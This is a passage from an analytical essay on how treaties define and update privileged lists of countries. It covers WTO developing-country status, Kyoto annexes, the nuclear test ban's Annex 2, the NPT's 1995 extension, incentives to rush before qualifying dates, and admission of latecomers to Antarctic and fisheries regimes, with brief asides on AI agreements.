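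China gave up less than the headlines suggested. Kanth (2025), in *Trade*, reported that China kept its status as a developing country and its rights under existing agreements, and that China said the decision set no precedent for any other treaty. Several negotiators told Kanth that the move might not mean much, since few WTO negotiations were taking place. China had also had fewer privileges than other developing countries from the start, such as an allowance of 8.5% rather than 10% for some farm subsidies.

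WTO members still disagree over self-declaration. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States called self-declaration the root of the organisation's dysfunction. China replied that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. The WTO (2026) reported that in October the diplomat leading the development talks was still identifying themes for discussion. Members have made more progress by changing particular rules, without having to decide which countries are still developing. The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) describes a March decision on how special treatment works in the agreements on food safety and technical standards, and a July decision on technology transfer to the poorest members.

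### The climate convention's lists

Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention named the 24 members of the OECD, an organisation of rich market economies, and eleven states of the former Soviet bloc. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for nearly all of them, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–12. China, India and the other developing countries had no targets.

In 1990 the lists matched the sources of emissions fairly well. The Annex I countries emitted about two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and China about 11%. By 2024 the Annex I share had fallen to about a third, and China's had risen to about 32%.

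The drafters of the UN climate convention expected its lists of countries to be updated, and the convention called for a review by the end of 1998. But the parties could move a country only with its approval. The countries that later joined Annex I were small European states, among them Slovenia, Croatia, Malta and Cyprus. Those four also left the ozone treaty's developing tier. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD in the 1990s but stayed out of Annex I. Romania was in Annex I from the beginning, although the ozone treaty treated it as a developing country until 2008.

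The exemption for developing countries helped keep the United States, which would have been the largest participant, out of the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States to limit emissions without also scheduling limits for developing countries. President Clinton signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Bush cited both the exemption of China and India and the cost to the American economy, so a better list of exempt countries might not have been enough to win US support. Japan and Russia later refused targets for the years after 2012, and Canada withdrew. All three complained that the biggest emitters had no obligations.

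The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no annexes. Every country sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years that goes further than the last. Developed countries "should" take the lead, but the agreement does not say which countries are developed. Negotiators dropped the list by making the duty so flexible that nobody needed an exemption. As a result, they lost control over how much each country cuts, and the pledges together fall well short of the agreement's temperature goal.

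The old division survives in the rules on who pays. Developed countries still have the duty to finance climate action in poorer ones. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, rich countries pressed China and the Gulf states to contribute as well, but the final text only encourages developing countries to do so. China has kept its status as a developing country but has been more willing to change its target. On 24 September 2025, the day after Li's announcement on trade, President Xi Jinping promised to cut China's emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035, the country's first pledge of an absolute cut.

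### Forty-four countries that can each block a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 (Kimball 2018, *The NPT at 50*). It cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in its Annex 2 ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

Britain, Russia and China had insisted that the ban should not start without India, Pakistan and Israel. A rule about reactors covered all three without singling them out. India objected that the treaty put pressure on a country that had already refused to join, and it blocked agreement in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

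By the end of 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had just withdrawn its ratification. The other countries can't remove a country from the list, because the treaty's amendment procedure applies only once the treaty is in force. They can hold conferences to encourage ratification but can't waive it. The list also doesn't change as nuclear technology spreads. The United Arab Emirates has run a nuclear power station since 2020 but is not on the list, while Peru and Bangladesh are.

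The Kyoto Protocol had a less strict rule for entry into force. It required 55 ratifications, including Annex I countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36%, so the Protocol could enter into force without it, and did so in 2005 after Russia ratified. Russia had a strong bargaining position while the others waited, but the Protocol didn't name any country whose ratification was required.

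The test ban has had some effect even without entering into force. In the 25 years after India's and Pakistan's 1998 tests, no country except North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin without the missing ratifications.

### The nuclear treaty's 25-year term

The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT have promised to negotiate towards disarmament, which would end their special status in practice, but the promise has no deadline. For its first 25 years, the treaty did have one date that gave the other members some power over these five states.

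The first American and Soviet drafts set no time limit on the treaty. In August 1965 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested that countries without nuclear weapons renounce them only for a fixed period, while the nuclear powers negotiated on disarmament and security guarantees. Non-aligned countries objected that this still placed duties on only one side, according to Timerbaev. Two years later Italy proposed that the treaty run for a set number of years and then renew automatically for every country that had not given six months' notice. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, wanted renewal every five years. Switzerland argued that nuclear science was changing too unpredictably for a permanent commitment, and that a fixed term would give the nuclear powers time to take concrete steps on arms.

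In January 1968 the co-chairmen agreed that a conference would decide once, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". The conference could not end the treaty immediately, as Timerbaev points out, but a single short extension would have ended it a few years later. The decision needed only a majority of the parties, so the five nuclear-weapon states could not veto it as they could any amendment.

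The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension, and more than 100 countries sponsored a Canadian draft proposing one. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed extending the treaty for 25 years at a time. On 11 May the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote.

The five made several promises in connection with this decision. In April they had pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty, and the Security Council acknowledged those pledges in a resolution. The conference's principles called for a test ban by 1996, early talks on ending production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.

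The results were poor. China tested a weapon four days after the extension, and France resumed testing that September, though both stopped in 1996. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it is still not in force because some of the states listed in its Annex 2 have not ratified it. The talks on bomb material have never properly begun. At the 2000 review conference the five made a stronger commitment, an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals totally, but again set no date.

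Critics of the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely argue that the members without nuclear weapons gave up their main leverage. Until then, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had needed a majority of the parties to extend the treaty. Once no further vote was required, a disappointed member could only complain at review conferences or leave. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the five has joined.

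The non-nuclear states had less leverage than that argument implies. To use it, they would have had to threaten to let the treaty lapse, and many of them needed it more than the five nuclear states did because it restrained their own neighbours. The big cuts in American and Russian arsenals also had more to do with the end of the Cold War than with pressure from other members. Still, the five made concessions to get the extension in 1995, including a deadline for the test ban. Under Indonesia's proposal, they would have needed a majority again in 2020 and would probably have had to offer more.

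### What makes a list age badly

A list of countries goes out of date if it isn't updated as the countries change. How much damage this does depends on what happens if nobody acts and on who must agree to change the list.

| Special status | If nobody acts | Who must agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Developing country under the Montreal Protocol | The country stays on the list, but each delay runs out | In practice, the country and then the other parties |
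| Exemption from the WTO's ban on export subsidies | It ends after three years above the income limit | WTO members, to prolong it |
| Exemption from WTO patent rules | It ends in 2034, or earlier if the country graduates | WTO members, to prolong it |
| Self-declared developing country at the WTO | It continues | The country itself |
| No emission target under Kyoto | It continued | The country itself, and the other parties |
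| Annex 2 state that has not ratified the test ban | The treaty stays out of force | The state itself, by ratifying |
| Nuclear-weapon state under the NPT | It continues | All five, and a majority of the parties |

When a country has to agree to its own graduation, it usually agrees only after the status has lost most of its value. The five countries that left the ozone treaty's list were in the EU or on their way to joining, and China gave up special treatment in negotiations that were hardly taking place. A threshold removes the need for consent, but the parties have to check periodically which countries have crossed it. The parties to the ozone treaty stopped checking in 1999, while the UN still reviews its list of the poorest countries every three years.

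An expiry date for the privilege matters more than an accurate list of who gets it. The ozone treaty's list is at least as outdated as Kyoto's was, and still counts Qatar and Singapore as developing countries. It has caused far less conflict because every country on it must eventually make the cuts. Kyoto set no date by which China would need a target, and the list became a reason for other countries to leave. Vetoes are the worst case, because the countries that hold them can block their removal.

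An expiry date can fail too. Beneficiaries need time to adjust, which India did not get when its exemption from the subsidy rules ended, and someone has to be able to enforce the date. Beneficiaries will also ask for more time, as the poorest countries have with the patent rules. But they then have to persuade the other members to grant it. The NPT has had no expiry date since 1995, so its other members have to persuade the five nuclear-weapon states to give up their special status.

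## Rushing to qualify before the date

A qualifying date determines who gets a privilege, whereas an expiry date determines how long it lasts. If negotiators announce a qualifying date that is still in the future, they give states a reason to hurry. A treaty meant to stop states from building something could then lead some of them to build it sooner.

A state gains by speeding up when the rise in its chance of qualifying, multiplied by the value of the status, is greater than the cost of speeding up:

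(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

Here p₀ is the state's chance of qualifying at its normal pace, p₁ is its chance if it hurries, V is the value of the status, and C is the extra cost of hurrying.

Suppose a state has a 0.2 chance of qualifying before the date at its normal pace and a 0.6 chance if it hurries. It values the status at 100, and hurrying costs 30. Hurrying raises its chance by 0.4, which is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, for a net gain of 10. The state would have no reason to hurry if it valued the status at less than 75, or if the date were so close that hurrying raised its chance by less than 0.3. The same calculation would apply to a government deciding whether to rush a large AI training run.

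If the date has already passed, a state can no longer change whether it qualifies. Hurrying still costs 30 and gains nothing, unless the state thinks the negotiators may move the date. If they might replace it with a future date on the same terms as before, the expected gain from hurrying is 40 times the probability that they do, so hurrying is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.75. If hurrying cost 10, the probability would need to be above only 0.25.

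### Why India did not test in time

The NPT's cutoff date was already almost eight months past when it first appeared in a draft, so no government could rush to meet it. The risk of a rush came in the two years before that, when drafts had no cutoff date and a state with an advanced nuclear programme could have guessed that it still had time to qualify.

India was the most likely candidate. A reactor supplied by Canada had been running near Bombay since 1960, and by 1965 India had a plant that could extract plutonium from its fuel. In October 1964, shortly before China's first test, the head of India's atomic energy programme, Homi Bhabha, said that India could explode a bomb within eighteen months of deciding to do so. On that estimate, India had to decide by the end of June 1965 to have a bomb before the cutoff. The first American draft of the treaty came out on 17 August. If India had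 decided to build a bomb that day, it would have had one by the same estimate in mid-February 1967, about six weeks after the cutoff.

Bhabha was probably too optimistic as well. India tested in May 1974, almost two years after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had reportedly approved building the device, and its scientists had already done several years of design work.

India also never ordered a test in the 1960s. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed only preliminary work on peaceful explosions. He and Bhabha died in January 1966, and Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed a bomb and stopped the work. India was short of food that year and depended on American grain, and a test would have risked that supply. Few Indian government records on nuclear policy are open, so it isn't clear whether ministers considered the cutoff. They may have misjudged what the treaty would mean for India,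 or hoped for a more balanced one.

The status also looked less valuable in 1966 than it does now. Nobody yet knew the treaty's terms, and the suppliers' rule that shut India out of most nuclear trade came only in 1992. A recognised nuclear-weapon state, unlike a latecomer, could still qualify under American law for help with designing weapons, but Shaker notes that only Britain had ever received it.

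India therefore probably could not have tested in time once a date was under discussion. The result might have been different if the draft of August 1965 had named a future date, say 1 January 1970. India would have had more than four years to test, and so would Sweden, which had studied how to build a bomb.

Since 1967, states have had little reason to expect a later cutoff date, because each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a change to the definition and none has ever proposed one. The exemption that suppliers gave India in 2008 is more of a problem, because it gave a latecomer some of the trade that recognised status brings, even though it left the legal date unchanged. Another country might reasonably think that building a bomb after the date could still bring some benefit.

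### Baseline years that were still to come

A country can also gain from rushing when a treaty bases the country's future limits on how much it produces or uses in years still to come. It doesn't have to reach a threshold, because every extra tonne raises its limits.

When the parties agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016, rich countries' baseline years for HFCs were already over, but developing countries' were still to come. On China's timetable, a country that used one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years raised its baseline by one tonne. This let it use a total of 16.4 extra tonnes from 2024 to 2044, more than five times the three tonnes it had added, and an extra fifth of a tonne every year after that.

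Some Chinese manufacturers sped up construction of HFC plants to be ready before the baseline years and compete for larger quotas later, according to *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) in the trade journal China Chemical Reporter. They had already seen HCFC prices rise when China introduced production quotas for those chemicals. In 2019 the industry added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of HFC-32, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a.

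This is fairly good evidence of some companies' motives but poor evidence of how much the baseline rose, because the figures are for capacity rather than output, and companies would have built some of those plants anyway to supply makers of air conditioners. China's HFC use in 2023 was 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, only 85% of its baseline, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, which implies a baseline of about 905 million tonnes. That total doesn't show how much rushing raised the baseline either, because the formula adds 65% of the HCFC baseline, which would have left China room to grow even if nobody had rushed.

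China froze new production capacity for five common HFCs two years before the treaty required a freeze on production, as Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reported. IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* reported that projects that already had environmental approval were exempt. The exemption was, in effect, another grandfathering cutoff, and it favoured companies that had applied early.

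HCFCs had raised the same problem a decade earlier. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* set developing countries' baseline at their average for 2009 and 2010. The parties agreed this on 22 September 2007, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, so governments had about fifteen months' notice before the baseline period began. Rich countries' limits on HCFC production are based on 1989 figures, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C* shows. HCFC use in developing countries was already growing in 2006, so a higher figure for 2009 would be expected even without a rush. The parties also reduced the opportunity for a rush by replacing the old timetable's base year of 2015 with earlier years.

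The growth in some developing countries' CFC use before their 1999 freeze is no better as evidence of rushing, because CFCs were cheap and more people could afford refrigerators.

### A race for jack mackerel

The clearest admission of a rush comes from the fishery for Chilean jack mackerel, an oily fish that people eat in much of Africa and that factories grind into feed for farmed salmon. No international body managed the fish on the high seas of the South Pacific in 2006, when governments began negotiating the agreement that created the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO).

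SPRFMO's official history, *Information Paper for the Review Panel* (2013), shows that the qualifying period kept moving. In early May 2007, with almost eight months of the year left, the governments agreed that the total tonnage of their vessels in 2008 and 2009 should not exceed the 2007 level. In November 2009 they switched to voluntary catch limits, based on what each had caught in 2007, 2008 or 2009. Fleets that had kept growing after the first freeze therefore lost nothing by doing so, and may have gained.

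*Free for all decimates fish stocks in the southern Pacific*, a Center for Public Integrity investigation by journalists in eight countries, describes fleets hurrying to stake their claims. Gerard van Balsfoort, head of a Dutch-based association of trawler companies, told reporters that his members went there because it was one of the few areas with free entry. If they had waited, he said, others "could have closed the gate".

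His account is good evidence of why Dutch companies went, but the catch figures don't show how much of the race was due to the rules. Distant-water fleets had been expanding quickly since 2000, and governments adopted the first freeze because of that growth. The fleets' catches peaked in 2007 and then fell sharply as fish became scarce. The stock shrank by 79% between 2001 and 2010.

One late claim may have involved no fishing at all. On 17 November 2009, just after the new rule, Russia notified SPRFMO that a ship called the Lafayette would fish for jack mackerel that season. SPRFMO staff had read that the ship was a processing vessel and asked for an explanation. Russia replied that the ship would fish as a trawler, and on 30 December, a day before the last base year ended, reported that it was actively fishing. French inspectors boarded the ship in Tahiti in January 2010 and found no fishing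 gear. Its owner said that the ship could not fish alone but could hold one end of a net. Sending a notification costs almost nothing, so a claim like this is worth making even if it has only a small chance of success.

Broader studies of fishing quotas have found mixed results. Lawson and Smith, in *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect of total allowable catch*, looked at seven quotas for tuna and similar fish in the Atlantic. Fishing intensified before some quotas began and declined before others. Lawson and Smith could not tell whether boats had raced to beat a quota or whether heavy fishing had led governments to impose one.

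### Nuclear tests before the test ban

Governments and companies also rush to act before a ban simply because they still can, even when acting early gives them no special status under it. France and China both tested nuclear weapons while negotiators were finishing the test-ban treaty of 1996.

President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would end its three-year pause with up to eight nuclear tests and would then sign the treaty banning them. France carried out six, from September 1995 to January 1996. It wanted to finish work on a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations that could replace testing. The government presented the tests as a last series before the ban, which is strong evidence that the approaching deadline explains their timing. France would probably have wanted the data at some point anyway.

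The evidence that China rushed is weaker. China tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996, but it had tested once or twice a year since 1992, so there was no obvious acceleration. It announced a moratorium when it carried out its last test, on 29 July 1996, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature. The ban is therefore a better explanation for the end of China's testing than for the tests themselves.

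This behaviour is easier to study at marine reserves because satellites can track individual boats. Lawson and Smith cite a Pacific reserve where fishing rose by 130% after the announcement, about a year before the ban began. But Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found no such rush at a reserve off the US Atlantic coast. A few tuna boats appeared there in the two months between announcement and closure, but activity just outside the boundary matched theirs, which suggests they came because fishing was good that autumn. The boats also had little reason to hurry, since less than 1% of their usual fishing took place inside the reserve.

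### Ways to reduce the rush

Setting the cutoff in the past is the simplest remedy, and it worked for the NPT, but governments and companies can learn to expect it. Fleets that know quotas usually follow past catches have a reason to enter any unregulated fishery before anyone proposes a treaty. A past date also gives no credit to a country that could have acted but held back. And it doesn't prevent false claims about what happened. When SPRFMO's members chose 2010 as a new base year, after that year had ended, Russia and Peru both claimed what appeared to be the same 40,000 tonnes of fish, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

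**Averaging several years** reduces the gain from a brief surge. An extra 900 tonnes in one year raises a three-year average by only 300 tonnes. SPRFMO's 2009 rule instead let each government use any one of three years, so a single good year could count in full. But averaging does little against a country that can keep its output high throughout the period, as the calculation for China's HFC timetable shows. A longer period would make that more expensive, but it would also delay the limits if all the years are still to come.

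The Montreal Protocol limited how far a developing country could raise its CFC baseline by setting a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. In the mid-1990s, this gave China a ceiling of about 360,000 tonnes a year, several times what it used, so the ceiling did almost nothing to restrain the largest producer in the tier. It restricted small, fairly rich countries such as Singapore more tightly. A ceiling also works only for things that come in amounts, so it could not be applied to a yes-or-no condition such as whether a country has exploded a bomb.

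Negotiators can also **keep the date secret** until they have settled it. Uncertainty seems to discourage some people from rushing. A witness before Canada's fisheries committee, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, could not recall fishermen building up their fleets before individual quotas were introduced, and thought this was because doing so was too risky. But the members of a treaty have to agree to the date, and a leak becomes more likely as more governments know it. Governments in the negotiations could also act on the date while others could not. In 1967, India would have had this advantage over Pakistan, because only India had a seat on the Geneva committee.

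## Starting with a few states and admitting others later

A treaty doesn't need a qualifying date if a few willing states start it and admit others as they become ready. No government then has a deadline to rush to meet, and the founders can agree on stricter rules than a conference of every country would accept. Six states founded the European Community this way when other Western European governments did not want to integrate their economies as closely. But until other states join, the strict rules bind only the founders, which are the states that needed them least.

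### Why the order of joining can matter

The best-known argument for starting with a few states comes from *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998). In its model, states can be ranked by how much they want to cooperate. Members choose a single policy by a two-thirds vote, and all of them must follow it. An agreement is "deeper" if it requires more of each member.

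*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) restates the model with eleven states and a simple majority, so the winning policy is the one the middle member prefers. The middle member is the sixth most willing state if all eleven join, but the third most willing if only the five most willing join.

A smaller example with the two-thirds rule shows the effect of the order of joining. Five countries share a polluted sea. A would like everyone to cut pollution by 50%, B by 40%, C by 30%, D by 20% and E by 10%. They start from no cut and raise it one percentage point at a time as long as two-thirds of the members vote in favour. They can lower it later in the same way.

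| Members | Votes needed | Cut for every member |
|---|---|---|
| All five from the start | 4 of 5 | 20% |
| A, B and C as founders | 2 of 3 | 40% |
| D joins the founders | 3 of 4 | 40% |
| E joins too | 4 of 5 | 40% |

When all five countries start together, D and E vote against any cut above 20%, and the other three are one vote short of the four they need. When A, B and C start alone, A and B outvote C and set the cut at 40%. Once D and E have joined, C, D and E want a smaller cut but also lack a fourth vote, so the same five countries end up with twice the cut. If C, D and E had been the founders, they would have settled on 20%, and A and B could not have raised it after joining.

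This result depends mostly on the two-thirds rule. Under a simple majority, C, D and E could reduce the cut to 30% as soon as E joined, the same level all five would have settled on if they had started together.

Until the others join, starting with three countries can also reduce sea pollution less than starting with all five. If the five countries pollute equally and outsiders cut nothing, the three founders reduce total pollution by 24%, more than the 20% that all five would achieve together. But if E pollutes as much as the other four combined, the founders reduce it by only 15%.

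The example also assumes that D and E will join. E wants a 10% cut but would have to make a 40% cut. The usual advice is to admit such countries only after they become more willing, which some never do.

### What changes when members have different duties

Gilligan's main objection is that most treaties do not hold every member to the same standard. If two countries want to clean up a sea and a third wants to keep polluting it, he argues, the two gain nothing by relaxing their own limits to please the third, which does not want its neighbours to pollute. They can give it a looser limit instead.

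In his own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the others accept or refuse. In his example with five states, four would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would emit two.

| | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, which proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
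| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

State 5 gets easy terms and cuts by only a third, but admitting it still makes states 2, 3 and 4 cut more. They benefit from state 5's reduction, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would rather refuse. In this model, broadening the treaty never reduces the cuts made by the states that receive the proposal.

The model's weak point is its treatment of free riding. State 5 would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts without making any itself. It signs only because the model assumes that a single refusal means no treaty at all for that round, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. Real treaties usually take effect once some number of states have ratified, and India and China could stay out of the Montreal Protocol while others cut their CFCs.

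His historical cases are more persuasive. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's CFC use, and its members did not all have the same obligations. The euro is different because its members must share a monetary policy, and its founders did set strict conditions for entry. Separate terms also take more work to negotiate. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier weigh that extra work against the waste of offering every state the same inducements, regardless of how burdensome each would find compliance.

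Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off between breadth and depth holds when a large group of states first negotiates a trade deal, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) point out in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth is hard to measure on one scale. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* offers some theoretical support for starting small even without a voting rule, since it finds that a coalition that begins small can grow large over time.

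Whether to start with a small group depends largely on the kind of duty. A treaty that sets limits in tonnes can admit a reluctant country on a slower timetable, so there is less reason to keep anyone out. A promise not to build a bomb is much harder to weaken in this way, so the case for a small, strict group is stronger for duties of that kind.

### Earning a vote in Antarctica

*The Antarctic Treaty* of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, has admitted new decision-makers for decades. Article IX gives the twelve governments that negotiated the treaty an unconditional place at the meetings that run Antarctica. Any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, but a country that joined later takes part in decisions only "during such time as" it carries out "substantial scientific research activity" there, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition.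 A later member that stopped its research could therefore, on the text, lose its vote, whereas a founder would keep its own.

The vote is valuable because every voting member, known as a consultative party, must approve each measure. Only consultative parties may send inspectors to one another's bases. The United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian sites, among others, in January 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

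The Antarctic Treaty now has 58 parties, of which 29 have a vote: the twelve founders and 17 that qualified later, as Ferrada (2026) reports in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *List of Parties*, China joined in June 1983 and had a vote by October 1985, while Brazil waited eight years for one and Bulgaria almost twenty.

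In 1983 Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda brought the question of Antarctica to the UN General Assembly. Australia replied for the treaty's voting members in a letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Antarctica* (1983), that the treaty "is open to all countries of the world". That was roughly true of joining, but not all members could vote. According to United Nations records, Antigua and Barbuda's delegate later spoke of growing world opinion against management by an "exclusive club".

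Applicants have always needed more than research to get a vote. Every existing voting member must agree to admit them, and since 1998 they must also have accepted the treaty's environmental protocol. Nobody has precisely defined "substantial" research, but Ferrada finds that members now consider an applicant's published science, logistics and cooperation with other countries, and whether it has a stable national programme.

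Belarus applied for consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty in 2019, and Canada applied in 2021. Ukraine has blocked Belarus, which supported Russia's invasion, and Russia and China have blocked Canada, according to Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026). Canada's critics object on scientific grounds that it has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure and no fully developed national programme. But the treaty mentions a station only as an example of serious research, and the two applications had become politically linked. In 2024 the official report of the annual meeting gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for the failure to agree on Belarus.

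At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, the Japanese hosts asked members to judge each application on its merits. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye all failed to get consensus, and procedural problems delayed Colombia's request until 2027. Türkiye seemed to come close to consensus in private talks, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*.

Existing members have a good reason to be cautious about admitting others, because every new voter is another possible veto. Suppose each voting member independently had a 2% chance of objecting to any given proposal. Twelve members would pass 78% of proposals, and 29 would pass 56%. Real objections come in blocs, so the true figures would differ, but adding members would still make proposals less likely to pass. The veto also protects what the founders have already agreed, since a newcomer can't weaken an existing rule unless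 all the others consent.

India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group has stalled under the same kind of consensus rule, but India also does not meet the group's usual criteria because it is outside the NPT. Under the Antarctic Treaty, a dispute over one applicant can hold up another, largely unrelated application.

### Making room for new fishing fleets

The Antarctic Treaty's voting members can keep an applicant waiting without losing much. Countries that manage fishing on the high seas often can't, because an applicant they turn away may fish there anyway.

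Tuna and many other valuable fish cross between national waters and the high seas. Regional fisheries organisations set a total catch for such a stock and divide it among their members. For a long time, these limits did not bind non-member countries, so their fleets could legally ignore them on the high seas. In 1994 Australia, New Zealand and Japan set up a commission to protect southern bluefin tuna. It did well at first but then came close to breakdown, partly because many outside fleets entered the fishery, according to FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*.

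A UN agreement of 1995, in force since 2001, tried to close this gap. Its parties may fish in a regional organisation's area only if they join the organisation or follow its rules. In return, the organisations must be open to any state with a real interest in the fishery. A newcomer can therefore expect a share of the catch, but the agreement does not fix how much. Under a draft of the article on new members, summarised by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, governments were to consider existing fishing effort, past fishing patterns, the needs of coastal communities and the interests of developing states. Founders can cite the first two factors to keep their quotas, and newcomers can cite the last two to ask for quotas of their own.

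Some simple figures show when founders gain by making room. Suppose they can take 100 tonnes a year from a well-managed stock. An outsider that ignores the limits would run the stock down until the founders caught 60 tonnes a year and the outsider 20. The founders then gain by admitting it for any share below 40 tonnes, and the outsider gains by joining for anything above 20. At 30 tonnes, the founders keep 70 and both sides are better off. In general, if M is the managed catch, and F and N are what the founders and the newcomer would catch as rivals, a share s suits both when

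N < s < M − F

But others may follow. A second newcomer on the same terms would leave the founders with 40 tonnes. If they could have caught 50 without managing the stock, they would have been better off not founding the organisation, and states that foresee this may never found one.

In *The New Member Problem in the Cooperative Management of the Northern Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, Pintassilgo tested the problem on a model of the eastern Atlantic stock. The best plan was to stop fishing for five years and then catch 40,000 tonnes a year. Newcomers did not threaten this plan when the stock was still depleted. The existing distant-water fleets, which would lose most to newcomers, could expect $503 million with cooperation and $30 million without it. Even if newcomers later took 90% of the quota for longline fishing, those fleets would get $50 million by cooperating.

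The founders' success in rebuilding the stock made the agreement more fragile. With fish plentiful again, breaking the agreement was worth $386 million to the same fleets. Cooperating was worth $635 million without newcomers, but that value fell in proportion to the share of the quota the fleets gave up. On those figures, the fleets would do better to break the agreement once newcomers held more than about 39% of the longline quota.

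Pintassilgo compared two remedies. Making newcomers wait before they could fish gave the founders some protection but did not generally stop free riding. Letting members sell their shares worked much better, because a newcomer then has to buy its quota from a founder, compensating the founder for making room. This works only if fleets that don't buy can be kept out, since no government will pay for fish that its boats can take for free. One of the rules proposed in *Transboundary Fishery Management* is more generous and divides the gains so that no existing member loses when the group grows.

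### What founders must offer, and what they must be able to withhold

A latecomer has to gain enough from joining to outweigh the burden of rules it did not choose. In the example of the polluted sea, E would have to cut 30 points more than it wants to. The founders could pay for part of that or give E longer to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did for developing countries. They could also offer a vote, but the offer has to be believable. After Canada's five years of waiting, a government might reasonably doubt that an Antarctic research programme will earn it a vote. A published test and a two-thirds vote on admission would be more dependable, although Ukraine alone could then no longer keep out an ally of its invader.

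Founders also need something that outsiders can't get without joining. Gilligan distinguishes between policies that a state can aim at particular countries, such as tariffs, and those it can't, such as its emissions. A cleaner sea benefits a state whether or not it joins. Treaties that produce such benefits need a separate inducement, which is why the limits on trade with non-parties mattered to the Montreal Protocol. The nuclear suppliers could withhold reactors and fuel, but they weakened that inducement when they exempted India.

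This kind of leverage fades as outsiders learn to make the goods. China and India could ignore the CFC trade limits because they had their own factories. If the United States and China founded an AI agreement, they could withhold advanced chips and access to their best closed models, but not the open-weight models that other countries had already downloaded. They would have less leverage each year they put off deciding how others could join.

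## Whether it is fair to reward those who came first

A latecomer may join a treaty because staying out would be worse, yet still think the terms unfair, and its opinion doesn't determine whether they are. In a 2006 article on global institutions, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has a right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. The same distinction applies to fairness, because governments can resent a fair rule or tolerate an unfair one for decades.

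Arguments about the NPT often confuse fairness with legitimacy, which Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), defines as a generally held belief that a rule is proper and ought to be obeyed. Some conservative critics of arms control dismiss complaints about the treaty's unfairness as a "cynical rationalization" by governments that want the bomb. Tannenwald replies that governments with no interest in a bomb regularly make the same complaints. That is good evidence that the complaints are sincere, though they could still be mistaken.

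### Claims from past use

Philosophers have examined the case for early movers most closely in the debate on greenhouse gases, where grandfathering means giving a country more emission rights because it emitted more in the past. Simon Caney, a political philosopher, wrote in 2009 that he knew of no colleague who defended it. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, took up the challenge by adapting John Locke's account of how people can come to own land that once belonged to nobody:

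1. The atmosphere was a commons that could absorb some greenhouse gas without harm.
2. Anyone who puts part of a commons to good use gains a claim to go on using it, as long as they waste nothing and leave "enough and as good" for others.
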